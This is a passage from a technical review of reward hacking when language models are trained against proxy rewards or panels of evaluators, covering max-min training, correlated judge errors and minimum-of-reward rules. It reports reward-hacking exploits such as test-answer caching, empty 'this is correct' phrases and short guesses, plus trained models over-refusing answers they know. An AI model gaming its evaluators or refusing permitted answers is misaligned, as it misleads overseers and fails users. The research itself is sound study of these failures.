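Max-min training improved on the reference policy in all five environments, while ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic environment. But ORPO had a higher true return than max-min in traffic, tomatoes and RLHF. Max-min did better than ORPO*, which uses the same discriminator training, in traffic and tomatoes. In the pandemic and glucose environments, max-min's lead over ORPO* is smaller than the reported spread of the results, so the better discriminator may explain most of its lead over ORPO there.

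The comparison with ORPO is also somewhat unfair to max-min, because Liu and colleagues chose $r$ by worst-case return, whereas ORPO's recommended settings come from a search that used the true reward.

The RLHF experiments also included a policy trained on the mean score of an ensemble of five small reward models. It reached a true return of 16.12, and its improvement over the reference policy was less than half of max-min's.

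None of the max-min policies has a positive worst-case return, so Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that any of them is better than the reference policy. Their true returns did improve in the experiments, but the bound doesn't imply this. The negative worst-case returns also show that the optimiser didn't find the best policy, since a policy identical to the reference policy scores 0. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point under certain assumptions, but a stationary point can be worse than the starting policy.

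The linear method did better against the rewards it is designed for, which are weighted sums of the proxy's features. Its worst-case return over those rewards was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. These guarantees would apply to the true reward if it used only those features, but the true traffic reward uses commuting time instead of speed, and the true pandemic reward includes political cost. With the features the true rewards use, the worst cases were −0.12 and −0.17. The true returns were still good, at −675 in traffic, which is close to ORPO, and −9.90 in the pandemic, which is the best of any method.

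Liu and colleagues also tested less adversarial rewards. In the traffic and pandemic environments, they drew 1,000 random sets of feature weights for each of several correlations, keeping only those that satisfied the correlation condition. Over a wide range of correlations, max-min policies had the highest average return and the lowest variance, while the reference policy consistently had the lowest average return. This suggests that max-min policies perform well under many plausible rewards, even though they score very poorly under a few rewards in the set.

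### Choosing a correlation nobody knows

The theorem's main premise is that the true reward belongs to the set. Any true reward that varies under the reference policy has some correlation $r$ with the proxy, so once standardised it belongs to the set for that $r$. For any policy with a positive proxy gain, the bound rises with $r$, so underestimating $r$ still gives a valid bound. If the real correlation is 0.6, developers who assume 0.4 get a bound that is lower than necessary, while those who assume 0.9 get one that may be false.

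Liu and colleagues tried nine values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in each environment and reported that they kept the one with the best worst-case return. This procedure doesn't estimate the real correlation. The worst-case returns also aren't comparable across policies, because each is computed with the $r$ used in training, and a higher $r$ gives the same policy a better worst-case return.

Even so, in the four environments with published results for every $r$, the policy trained at the chosen value had the best or second-best true return of the nine. Worst-case return alone doesn't explain the choice in the tomato environment, where $r=0.2$ did better than the chosen 0.4 (−0.72 against −1.37). The policy trained at 0.4 did spend much less time in situations that the reference policy never reached.

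With a poor choice of $r$, max-min training can produce a policy that is worse than the reference policy. Its true return was lower than the reference policy's in 23 of the 36 combinations of environment and $r$, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. The same happened with ORPO in 21 combinations when Liu and colleagues converted the same values of $r$ into penalty strengths. They note that these strengths cover a narrow range and that ORPO would need a wider search.

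Low values of $r$ often gave the worst results, even though they should make training more cautious and keep the policy near the reference policy. In the pandemic environment, $r=0.1$ gave a true return of −18.48, compared with −12.01 for the reference policy. Training also failed badly at maximising the worst-case return, which was about −74,000. The likely cause is the optimiser or the estimate of $L$, because the starting policy would have scored higher on the exact objective.

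Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose $r$. Among other suggestions, they propose starting with a moderate value, because policies trained at 0.3 or 0.4 performed well in the traffic and tomato environments across a range of assumed correlations. This advice would have failed in the other two environments. At $r=0.4$, the true return in the glucose environment was −113,500, compared with −79,700 for the reference policy. In the pandemic environment, it was −19.21.

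A better approach is to obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, calculate the correlation and use the lower end of its confidence interval. With 100 labelled examples and a sample correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. Using 0.34 makes the bound safer and only reduces the allowance from 1.33 to 1.13 times the squared gain.

However, a sample may miss the rare exploits that matter most. In the programming example, 100 responses from the reference policy have a 37% chance of containing no instance of trick A. If they contain none, the sample correlation would be exactly 1, because Evaluator 1 is right about everything else. The penalty would disappear and training would select trick A. More labels reduce this risk, but detecting an exploit that occurs once in a million responses would require millions of labels.

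Liu and colleagues' last suggestion, which they leave to future work, is to minimise the policy's largest regret over the possible values of $r$.

### Where the reference policy never goes

If the reference policy never takes some action in some state, the correlation does not constrain the reward for taking it there. The adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low, so a policy that takes the action in that state, however rarely, has no finite worst case. This is a strong deterrent in principle, but in practice it depends on whether the discriminator detects that the policy takes such actions.

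Liu and colleagues treated a situation as unvisited when the discriminator's output became infinite. They excluded these situations from the worst-case returns and separately reported the share of time each policy spent in them. In the traffic simulator, that share was about 3.8 in 10,000 for ORPO, 1.8 in 10,000 for ORPO* and zero for max-min. In the pandemic and glucose environments, they detected no unvisited situations for any policy, and they suggest that the discriminator may have been undertrained or unable to recognise rare events.

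They defend the exclusion on the grounds that every policy with a single unvisited situation would otherwise look equally bad, and that real rewards aren't infinitely low. For the tomato environment, where they could count visits directly, they also give a formula that assigns a minimum reward $R_{\min}$ to unvisited situations. The worst-case return is then

$$-1.37+0.0000101\,R_{\min}\quad\text{for max-min},\qquad -1.09+0.0000309\,R_{\min}\quad\text{for ORPO*}.$$

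They describe max-min as the more robust of the two because it spends less time in unvisited situations, but it has the better worst case only if $R_{\min}$ is below about −13,500, on a scale where the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy is 1. A reward that low is implausible for a wasted step in a watering task, but it might be plausible for an irreversible accident.

Language models give almost every possible response some positive probability, so they formally satisfy the support condition, but the chi-squared divergence is then hard to measure. Liu and colleagues estimate it for the language model by averaging the ratio of the two policies' probabilities over sampled responses. Suppose the trained policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 responses and the reference policy produces it once in a billion. The exploit adds about 1,000 to the true divergence, but a sample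 of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of missing it, and the estimated penalty would then leave it out.

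## Errors that every evaluator shares

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can discourage an exploit that fools every evaluator, because the penalty depends on how rarely the reference policy produces that exploit. A rule that uses only the evaluators' scores doesn't take that rarity into account. In the programming example, trick C fools both the test suite and the language-model judge. It could be a program that stores the expected test answers in what looks like an ordinary cache.

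| Rule | Honest solution | Trick A | Tricks A and B, half each | Trick C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 alone | 0.70 | **1.00** | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Mean of both evaluators | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.90** |
| Worst average score | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | **0.90** |
| Average worst score | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.90** |
| True quality | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Training on evaluator 1 alone selects trick A, whose true quality is 0.5. Training on the mean, or on either form of the minimum, selects trick C, whose true quality is only 0.1. Adding the second evaluator makes the outcome worse because it lowers the score of trick A, which fools only evaluator 1, and leaves trick C, which fools both, with the highest score.

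Penalising disagreement doesn't help, because the evaluators agree about trick C. Minimising worst-case regret also favours trick C, which has a worst-case regret of 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the honest solution.

### Why the scores can't reveal it

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this is a limit on what the scores can show. They split evaluator $i$'s score for a response into three parts:

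$$R_i(x,y)=R^*(x,y)+b_i(x)+e_i(x,y).$$

Each evaluator's score is the sum of true quality, an offset that is the same for all responses to a prompt, and an error that varies with the response and averages zero over the candidate responses. If a function $h(x,y)$ also averages zero over those responses, adding it to true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves every score unchanged.

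In one possible world, trick C is worth 0.1 and both evaluators overrate it by 0.8. In another, it is an excellent program worth 0.9 and both evaluators are right. The scores are identical, so any rule that uses only the scores makes the same choice in both worlds and is wrong in one of them. (The requirement that $h$ average zero only shifts the quality of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, which doesn't affect their order.)

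Afrin and Shihab state the result for the mean and for measures of disagreement. It takes one line to extend it to the minimum:

$$\min_i R_i=R^*+\min_i(b_i+e_i)=(R^*+h)+\min_i(b_i+e_i-h).$$

The minimum score is the same in both worlds, but its error differs by exactly $h$. The argument also applies to medians, penalised worst cases and learned weightings, because they are functions of the same scores.

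Moya and colleagues prove a similar limit on control for verifiers that only accept or reject. Even if developers know that some accepted responses are wrong, no correction to training based on the verdicts alone can guarantee fewer of these errors without losing correct responses. This is because the verdicts would be the same if the correct and incorrect accepted responses were swapped. The result also applies to a panel that accepts a response only if all its members do, since such a panel is a single verifier.

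When evaluators agree more closely, their mean score can be less accurate. Suppose five judges each have an error variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2). If their errors are independent, the variance among their scores for a response averages 0.032, and the error of their mean has a variance of 0.008. If instead 0.035 of each judge's error variance comes from a component that all five share, the variance among their scores averages only 0.004, but the error of their mean has a variance of 0.036.

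### How many judges a panel is worth

The same calculation gives an *effective number of judges*. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

With independent errors, $J_{\text{eff}}=J$. With any positive correlation, it can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges developers add.

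Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, supplies a real case. Nine language models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences from MultiNLI relate to each other, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18,$$

and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. If score errors had the same correlation and a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging nine judges would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.135. Nine independent judges would reduce it to 0.067.

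Taking the minimum over evaluators selects the most pessimistic of their individual errors but doesn't remove an error they all share. If each evaluator's error is a shared component $c$ plus an individual component $u_i$, then $\min_i(c+u_i)=c+\min_i u_i$.

### Selecting the best of many responses

A small average error can still do damage, because selection favours the responses with the largest errors. Suppose a policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt and developers keep the one with the highest mean score. Let $z_k$ be the error of that mean on response $k$, without the offset for the prompt. Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, in the sense that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda z_k}]\leq e^{\lambda^2v/2}$ for every $\lambda$. For normally distributed errors, $v$ is just the variance $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$. Then for every $\lambda>0$,

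$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_k z_k\Bigr]\;\leq\;\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda z_k}\bigr]\;\leq\;\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2},$$

and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives the bound $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Apart from the offset, this limits how much the mean score overstates the winner's quality on average. The winner's true quality can also fall short of the best response's by at most twice that amount, because the winner can overtake a better response only through a difference in their errors.

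The bound on overstatement grows slowly with the amount of search. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and Kohli's correlation, it is 0.36 for the best of 32 responses, 0.50 for the best of 1,000 and 0.71 for the best of a million. For nine independent judges and 1,000 responses, it is 0.25.

However, developers can't safely estimate $v$ from the variance in a sample. Suppose every judge overrates an exploit by 0.8, and the exploit turns up once in a million responses. The variance of this error is less than 0.000001, and using it for $v$ gives a bound of 0.004 for the best of a million responses. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of the million is the exploit, so the largest error averages about 0.5. The assumption holds when $v$ is about 0.023, which gives a bound of 0.80. Afrin and Shihab likewise warn that a covariance doesn't establish how rare large errors are.

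The bound also extends to searches that react to earlier scores, provided that large errors stay equally rare at every step, whatever happened in the steps before. A policy that has started to learn an exploit breaks this condition, so the bound applies much better to selection from a fixed policy than to training.

They also compared six rules for combining five judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each rule picked one of them. The table gives the results for 120 test problems.

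| Rule | Correct picks | Share correct, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 | 0.075 (0.033 to 0.125) |
| CARE, which models hidden influences on several judges | 11 | 0.092 (0.042 to 0.142) |
| Mean | 12 | 0.100 (0.050 to 0.158) |
| Minimum | 13 | 0.108 (0.058 to 0.167) |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 | 0.108 (0.058 to 0.167) |
| Weights based on the judges' error covariance | 13 | 0.108 (0.058 to 0.167) |

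The minimum's advantage over the mean is one problem in 120. A correct answer was available for 44 of the problems, and every rule missed at least 31 of those. The panel of five did pick a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, averaged over all possible choices of judge, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. But this was one task, and the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference between the rules. It also involved only selection, not training.

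### How often real evaluators err together

Kohli's panel is not unusual. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

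Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. A judge marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models weaker than itself. In training, this would reward a policy for learning its judge's mistakes.

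*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar two models' answers are beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

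Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose, even when they compared only models from different developers. This suggests that using stronger judges may not fix shared errors, though the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish what causes the similarity.

In Kohli's results, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The obvious remedies achieved little. Each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. Choosing the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Smarter voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap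 between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a simple majority on another.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 1.99. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people also share errors, but less than the judges do.

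None of these averages measures how often every evaluator overrates the same response, which is the figure that matters most for the average worst score. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't determine how often such joint failures happen.

The correlations between pairs of evaluators don't determine how often all the evaluators are wrong together. Suppose three evaluators are each wrong on half of all responses, and no two of them have correlated errors. If the errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on one response in eight. If instead either exactly one evaluator is wrong or all three are, with the four possible patterns equally likely, each is still wrong half the time and every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong on one response in four. If the number of wrong evaluators is always zero or two, with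 those four patterns equally likely, all three are never wrong together.

Chen measured joint failure among 67 models answering competition mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The interval around the 5.2% is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because it rests on only 17 problems. On programming problems, the rate of joint failure was 7.9%. These rates may not carry over to judges, because the models were answering questions rather than scoring responses. The questions were also fixed in advance, whereas training searches for responses that score well with every evaluator.

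### Shared errors during training

In an early test, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times into a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores differed on the responses that training produced. The differences were largest between reward models from different pretraining runs.

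Ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs. When the largest reward models chose among several summaries, a single model's choice beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared a pretraining run and 90% for five that didn't. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried using the minimum of the ensemble's scores. Overall, this did worse than the mean, the median or the mean minus a standard deviation, although the more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on the summarisation task.

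Policies trained on the ensemble mean still learned some exploits. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but about 50% of the policy's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short, vague summaries with few numbers.

Policies trained on the individual reward models showed most of the same changes, so taking the minimum of the models' scores would probably not have prevented them. Lists may be an exception, because only three of the five reward models raised the share of lists to about 50%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data, but that far from it their members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their conclusion, based on human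 preferences, is more negative than that of Coste and colleagues, who used synthetic labels.

A more recent experiment used evaluators from different companies. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without showing it any correct answers. The reward was the log probability of an evaluator answering "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

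Rentschler and Roberts then added three frozen evaluators from other developers and averaged the four logarithms. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging logarithms penalizes a single low score more than averaging probabilities does. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth assigns it 0.01, the combined score corresponds to a probability of about 0.31, well below the ordinary mean of 0.75. The policy therefore couldn't get close to the maximum reward while one evaluator gave "Yes" a very low probability. Rentschler and Roberts describe the final responses as templates that scored well with "most evaluators", which leaves open whether the minimum, which they didn't test, would have done better.

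*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that shared errors can also spread further than individual ones. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

The judges were uncertain about the capitals of former states. One gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic. That was too low to pass, because Yue and Vance had made each judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Across the 750 training questions, this judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states. The Llama model trained with it then declined to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, on questions not used in training. When the researchers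 blocked the words "I don't know", the model named 94% of those capitals correctly.

A majority vote of five judges, adjusted to the same strictness, didn't prevent this. Models trained on the vote refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known, no better than with a single judge. Four of the judges came from different laboratories, but when one of them rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The panel was still better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. A less strict panel would have rejected only two to four of the 12 training answers, but Yue and Vance didn't train a model with it.

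They also tracked wrong answers that judges accepted, and compared the effect on new questions with the effect on the training questions. The effect on new questions was 9% as large for wrong answers that one judge accepted more readily than the others, and 26% as large for those that all the judges tended to accept. Much of the difference came from features that the model could recognise in a new question, such as the form of the answer or the kind of question. A single judge's mistake mostly affects only the question it was made on, but a bias that all the judges share is more likely to follow a pattern the policy can learn.

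### More varied evaluators

If shared errors come from shared origins, developers may be able to reduce them by making the evaluators differ from an early stage. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this, since separate pretraining helped more than separate fine-tuning. Under the formula for the effective number of judges, halving the correlation in Kohli's panel from 0.39 to 0.20 would make its nine judges worth about 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2.

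The models in Kohli's panel came from seven families with separate pretraining and still made the same mistakes. Evaluators that work in different ways, such as a test suite, a person and a language model, seem more promising than adding a language model from another company. But trick C passes a test suite and also fools a reader. Using varied evaluators makes such exploits rarer, but the identification result still applies to those that remain.

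### Checking some answers exactly

Afrin and Shihab's result leaves room for outside information about quality, and the most direct source is an exact checker. Suppose developers can establish the true quality of responses on some share $s$ of the prompts, and the policy can't tell which prompts those are. If they include this check in the average worst score, a policy that always uses trick C scores

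$$0.9(1-s)+0.1s=0.9-0.8s.$$

This stays above the honest solution's 0.7 until the check covers a quarter of all prompts. Training against the lowest evaluator average makes much better use of a few checks, because the checker's average counts separately. Trick C's lowest average is then 0.1 for any $s$, provided there are enough checks to estimate the average reliably. No policy in the example can score above 0.7 with the checker, and only the honest solution reaches 0.7. The fixed-mixture condition also holds, with all the weight on the checker. In practice, most of the training signal may then come from the checked prompts, so the policy could overfit to them.

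Rentschler and Roberts needed surprisingly few checks. When they showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. Their reward, the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", may also help to explain the result. When the evaluator confidently answers "No", that probability is close to zero and its logarithm can be a large negative number, while the gain from fooling an evaluator that already leans towards "Yes" is small. Rentschler and Roberts also skipped GRPO's usual step of dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation, so the few checked prompts kept their larger influence.

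In Yue and Vance's experiments, models trained with an answer key, a much stronger judge or a judge that saw the reference answer refused at most 2% of the questions about former-state capitals. Another grader, which needed no outside knowledge, accepted the answer that at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples agreed on. Models trained with it refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama). This grader worked because the model already knew the capitals, but it wouldn't correct an error the model makes consistently.

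Training with a faulty answer key can make a model worse. On one dataset, a key that compared answers with short reference strings rejected 37–39% of the correct ones. Llama models trained with this key declined to answer 70% of new questions and performed worse than before training.

Developers can also use outside information to correct the training process. Moya and colleagues adjust each training step with the results of their audits. They prove that this correction reduces accepted errors and increases correct responses if it outweighs the verifier's pull towards errors. In their language-model experiment, the correction reversed a decline in correctness.

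Measuring how much error a panel shares is harder than correcting some of it. If developers compare the panel with one better but imperfect judge, they can't tell that judge's random errors from an error the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two reference judges solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. In practice, two reference judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they didn't agree on which open-ended responses were better. Where an exact answer was available, the method gave a valid guarantee from 80 pairs of responses, but the guarantee was too weak to rule anything out. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

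### Adding an evaluator after finding an exploit

Developers who discover trick C can add an evaluator that recognises it. This is where the minimum has a clear advantage over the mean. Suppose the new evaluator gives trick C 0.1 and the honest solution 0.7. Under either form of the minimum, trick C drops to 0.1 however many fooled evaluators are in the set. Under the mean with $m$ fooled evaluators, it scores

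$$\frac{0.9m+0.1}{m+1},$$

which is still above 0.7 if $m$ is greater than 3. In a panel of ten with nine fooled members, trick C averages 0.82 and continues to win.

The new evaluator covers only the exploit that developers know about. Further training favors responses that score well with the enlarged set, and the scores won't reveal any error that all its members still share, just as they didn't reveal trick C. Somebody therefore has to keep finding exploits without relying on the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits by comparing trained policies' responses with the preference data, and Rentschler and Roberts found the empty justifications by reading the model's answers.

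## Evaluators that reject good behaviour

Under the minimum, one evaluator's low score is enough to block trick C, but one mistaken low score can also block the best response available.

Even simple checks often make this mistake. *TinyV* (2025) finds that 38.5% of the mathematics answers a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. The main cause was ordinary language in the response or reference answer, which the rules failed to match.

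These mistakes add up when a response has to satisfy several checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, considers a checker that only accepts or rejects. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones. Once training subtracts the group's mean score, the signal is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

times as strong as a perfect checker's. With $\rho^+=0.2$ and $\rho^-=0.1$, for example, $J$ is 0.70. If developers take the minimum of several such checkers, a response passes only if all of them accept it. With independent errors, a second checker raises $J$ to 0.77, because few incorrect responses pass both. A third lowers it to 0.72, and with ten checkers it is only 0.35, because at least one of them rejects 65% of the correct responses.

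### How a veto rewards evasion

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One language-model judge scores accuracy, another scores clarity, and a crude safety filter gives a low score to any response that mentions a toxic gas. In this example, the accuracy judge scores every response correctly.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Filter | Mean | Lowest | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
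| Full answer, naming the products and the gas | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | **0.60** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Vague warning to be careful with chemicals | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.4** | 0.4 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The full answer has the highest mean score, but it ranks last by minimum score because the filter gives it 0.1. Training on the average worst score therefore selects the vague warning. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes the general problem that too much pessimism leads to underestimating good policies, which training then excludes.

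Averaging each evaluator's scores before taking the minimum weakens the veto. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half scores 0.55 on average with both the accuracy judge and the filter, and no policy has a higher lowest average. Its true quality is also 0.55, higher than the vague warning's 0.4, although it refuses half of the users for no reason.

With a penalised worst case, the effective reward can also rank the full answer first despite the filter's low score, but only if the adversary is weak enough, which here means $\beta$ above about 0.65. In the programming example, trick A lost to the honest solution only if $\beta$ was below about 0.61. No single value gives the right answer in both examples, because a rule that gives one low score enough weight to reject a trick also rejects a good answer when the low score is a mistake.

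With worst-case gain, the outcome depends on the reference policy. If it already gives the full answer, training keeps that answer because both alternatives lower the accuracy score. If it refuses, training keeps the refusal because both alternatives lower the filter's score.

### A larger set never raises the guarantee

Developers might hope to solve the problem by adding more evaluators. Let $A$ be a set of evaluators and $B$ a larger set that contains it. Every policy's lowest average over $B$ is at most its lowest average over $A$, because the minimum over $B$ includes everything in $A$. Taking the best policy for each set preserves the inequality:

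$$\max_\pi\min_{i\in B}J_i(\pi)\;\leq\;\max_\pi\min_{i\in A}J_i(\pi).$$

The same argument applies to the average worst score. With the accuracy judge alone, the highest average worst score in the example is 0.9. Adding the clarity judge reduces it to 0.8, and adding the filter reduces it to 0.4.

A lower guarantee isn't necessarily harmful. Adding the clarity judge lowers the guarantee but still leaves the full answer ranked first, whereas the filter does harm because it changes which response ranks first. If the accuracy judge had been unreliable, adding the clarity judge would also have made the set more likely to contain an evaluator that was right.

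The argument that limited the loss relative to the reference policy also limits it relative to the best policy. Let $\pi^\circ$ be the policy with the highest true quality and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest average worst score, and suppose the minimum doesn't overrate $\hat\pi$. Then

$$J^*(\hat\pi)\;\geq\;J^*(\pi^\circ)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\circ}\bigl[R^*-R_{\min}\bigr].$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the minimum underrates the best policy. In the example, this limit is 0.8 and the actual loss is 0.5. Developers can estimate the corresponding amount for the reference policy in advance, but not for the best policy, because they don't have its responses to grade.

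A veto is safe if the evaluator's rejections are reliable, even if its approvals are not. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives examples such as a required output format or a limit on which values an assignment may use. A solution that breaks such a rule is invalid, but one that obeys it may still be wrong. The paper also uses language models to search for specific errors, on the grounds that finding an error is easier than certifying a whole solution. But it warns that this method does not prevent the model from rejecting a valid solution.

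### Training on the minimum of correctness and brevity

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues tested the minimum as a training reward. They trained 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps of GRPO. One reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The other was 1 if the response was shorter than 200 tokens. The table gives results on 1,498 held-out problems, including results for the gated rule they propose. *Pass@4* is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

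| Training reward | pass@4 (1.7B) | Mean length | Correct and short | pass@4 (4B) | Mean length | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.006 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.043 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.119 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Gated | 0.453 | 220 | 0.164 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

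The minimum did no better than the sum. Both produced policies that state an answer in about nine tokens without working it out, and these guesses are sometimes right.

The minimum of the two rewards is 1 only for a response that is both correct and short, so a long correct solution gets zero, the same as a long wrong one. Before training, about 6.8% of the smaller model's responses were correct, but only 0.6% were correct and short, so roughly nine in ten correct responses got no reward. If a group of eight responses contains one short lucky guess and several long correct derivations, GRPO's rescaling gives the guess +2.65 and every other response −0.38. The update then makes the correct derivations less likely.

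The lower bound on true quality held throughout, because correctness was one of the two evaluators. The smaller model's average worst score rose from 0.006 to 0.125, and its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.068 to 0.125. If true quality is correctness, this isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition, since the policy ended up better than it started. But training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 0.310, with an average worst score of 0.043. Developers who chose the policy with the higher guaranteed lower bound would therefore choose the one that guesses, even though it is less accurate.

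The guessing policy isn't the best one even when policies are judged by their average worst score. The "correct and short" columns give that average, and the gated rule reached 0.164 and 0.332, compared with 0.125 and 0.205 for the policies trained on the minimum. Training on the minimum evidently got stuck because a policy that only writes nine-token answers rarely produces a short derivation and so is rarely rewarded for one.

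Another of Li and colleagues' runs supports this explanation. It added a brevity reward to the correctness reward, with a weight that adapts to keep at least half of responses short. Once more than half were short, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The models still ended at nine tokens, with pass@4 of 0.140 and 0.222. This run is the closest the paper comes to testing the worst average score, whose algorithm also moves weight to whichever evaluator is lagging. It suggests that the weight may move back to correctness too late.

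The damage was smaller for two Llama models on problems they found easier. The models learned to reason within a limit of 128 tokens, so training on the minimum still gave accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.77 for correctness alone. The minimum can reward useful behaviour when many correct solutions already satisfy both evaluators.

### When the evaluators almost never agree

Li and colleagues also replaced brevity with a reward for negative final answers, which imitates a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer, so no response to the other 95% can earn a reward under the minimum. The smaller model reached a pass@4 of 0.387, compared with 0.481 when trained on correctness alone, and gave negative answers no more often than it should. The larger model gave negative answers 76% of the time, and its pass@4 ended at 0.051, below the untrained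 model's 0.076.

A likely reason for the larger model's collapse is that it learned from the few rewarded problems to make its answers negative, then did so on every problem. When the correct answer is positive, the minimum across evaluators is zero for every response, so GRPO has no reward differences to correct the habit. The two Llama models failed in the same way. Before training, their pass@4 was 0.811 and 0.873, and it fell to 0.083 and 0.235 respectively.

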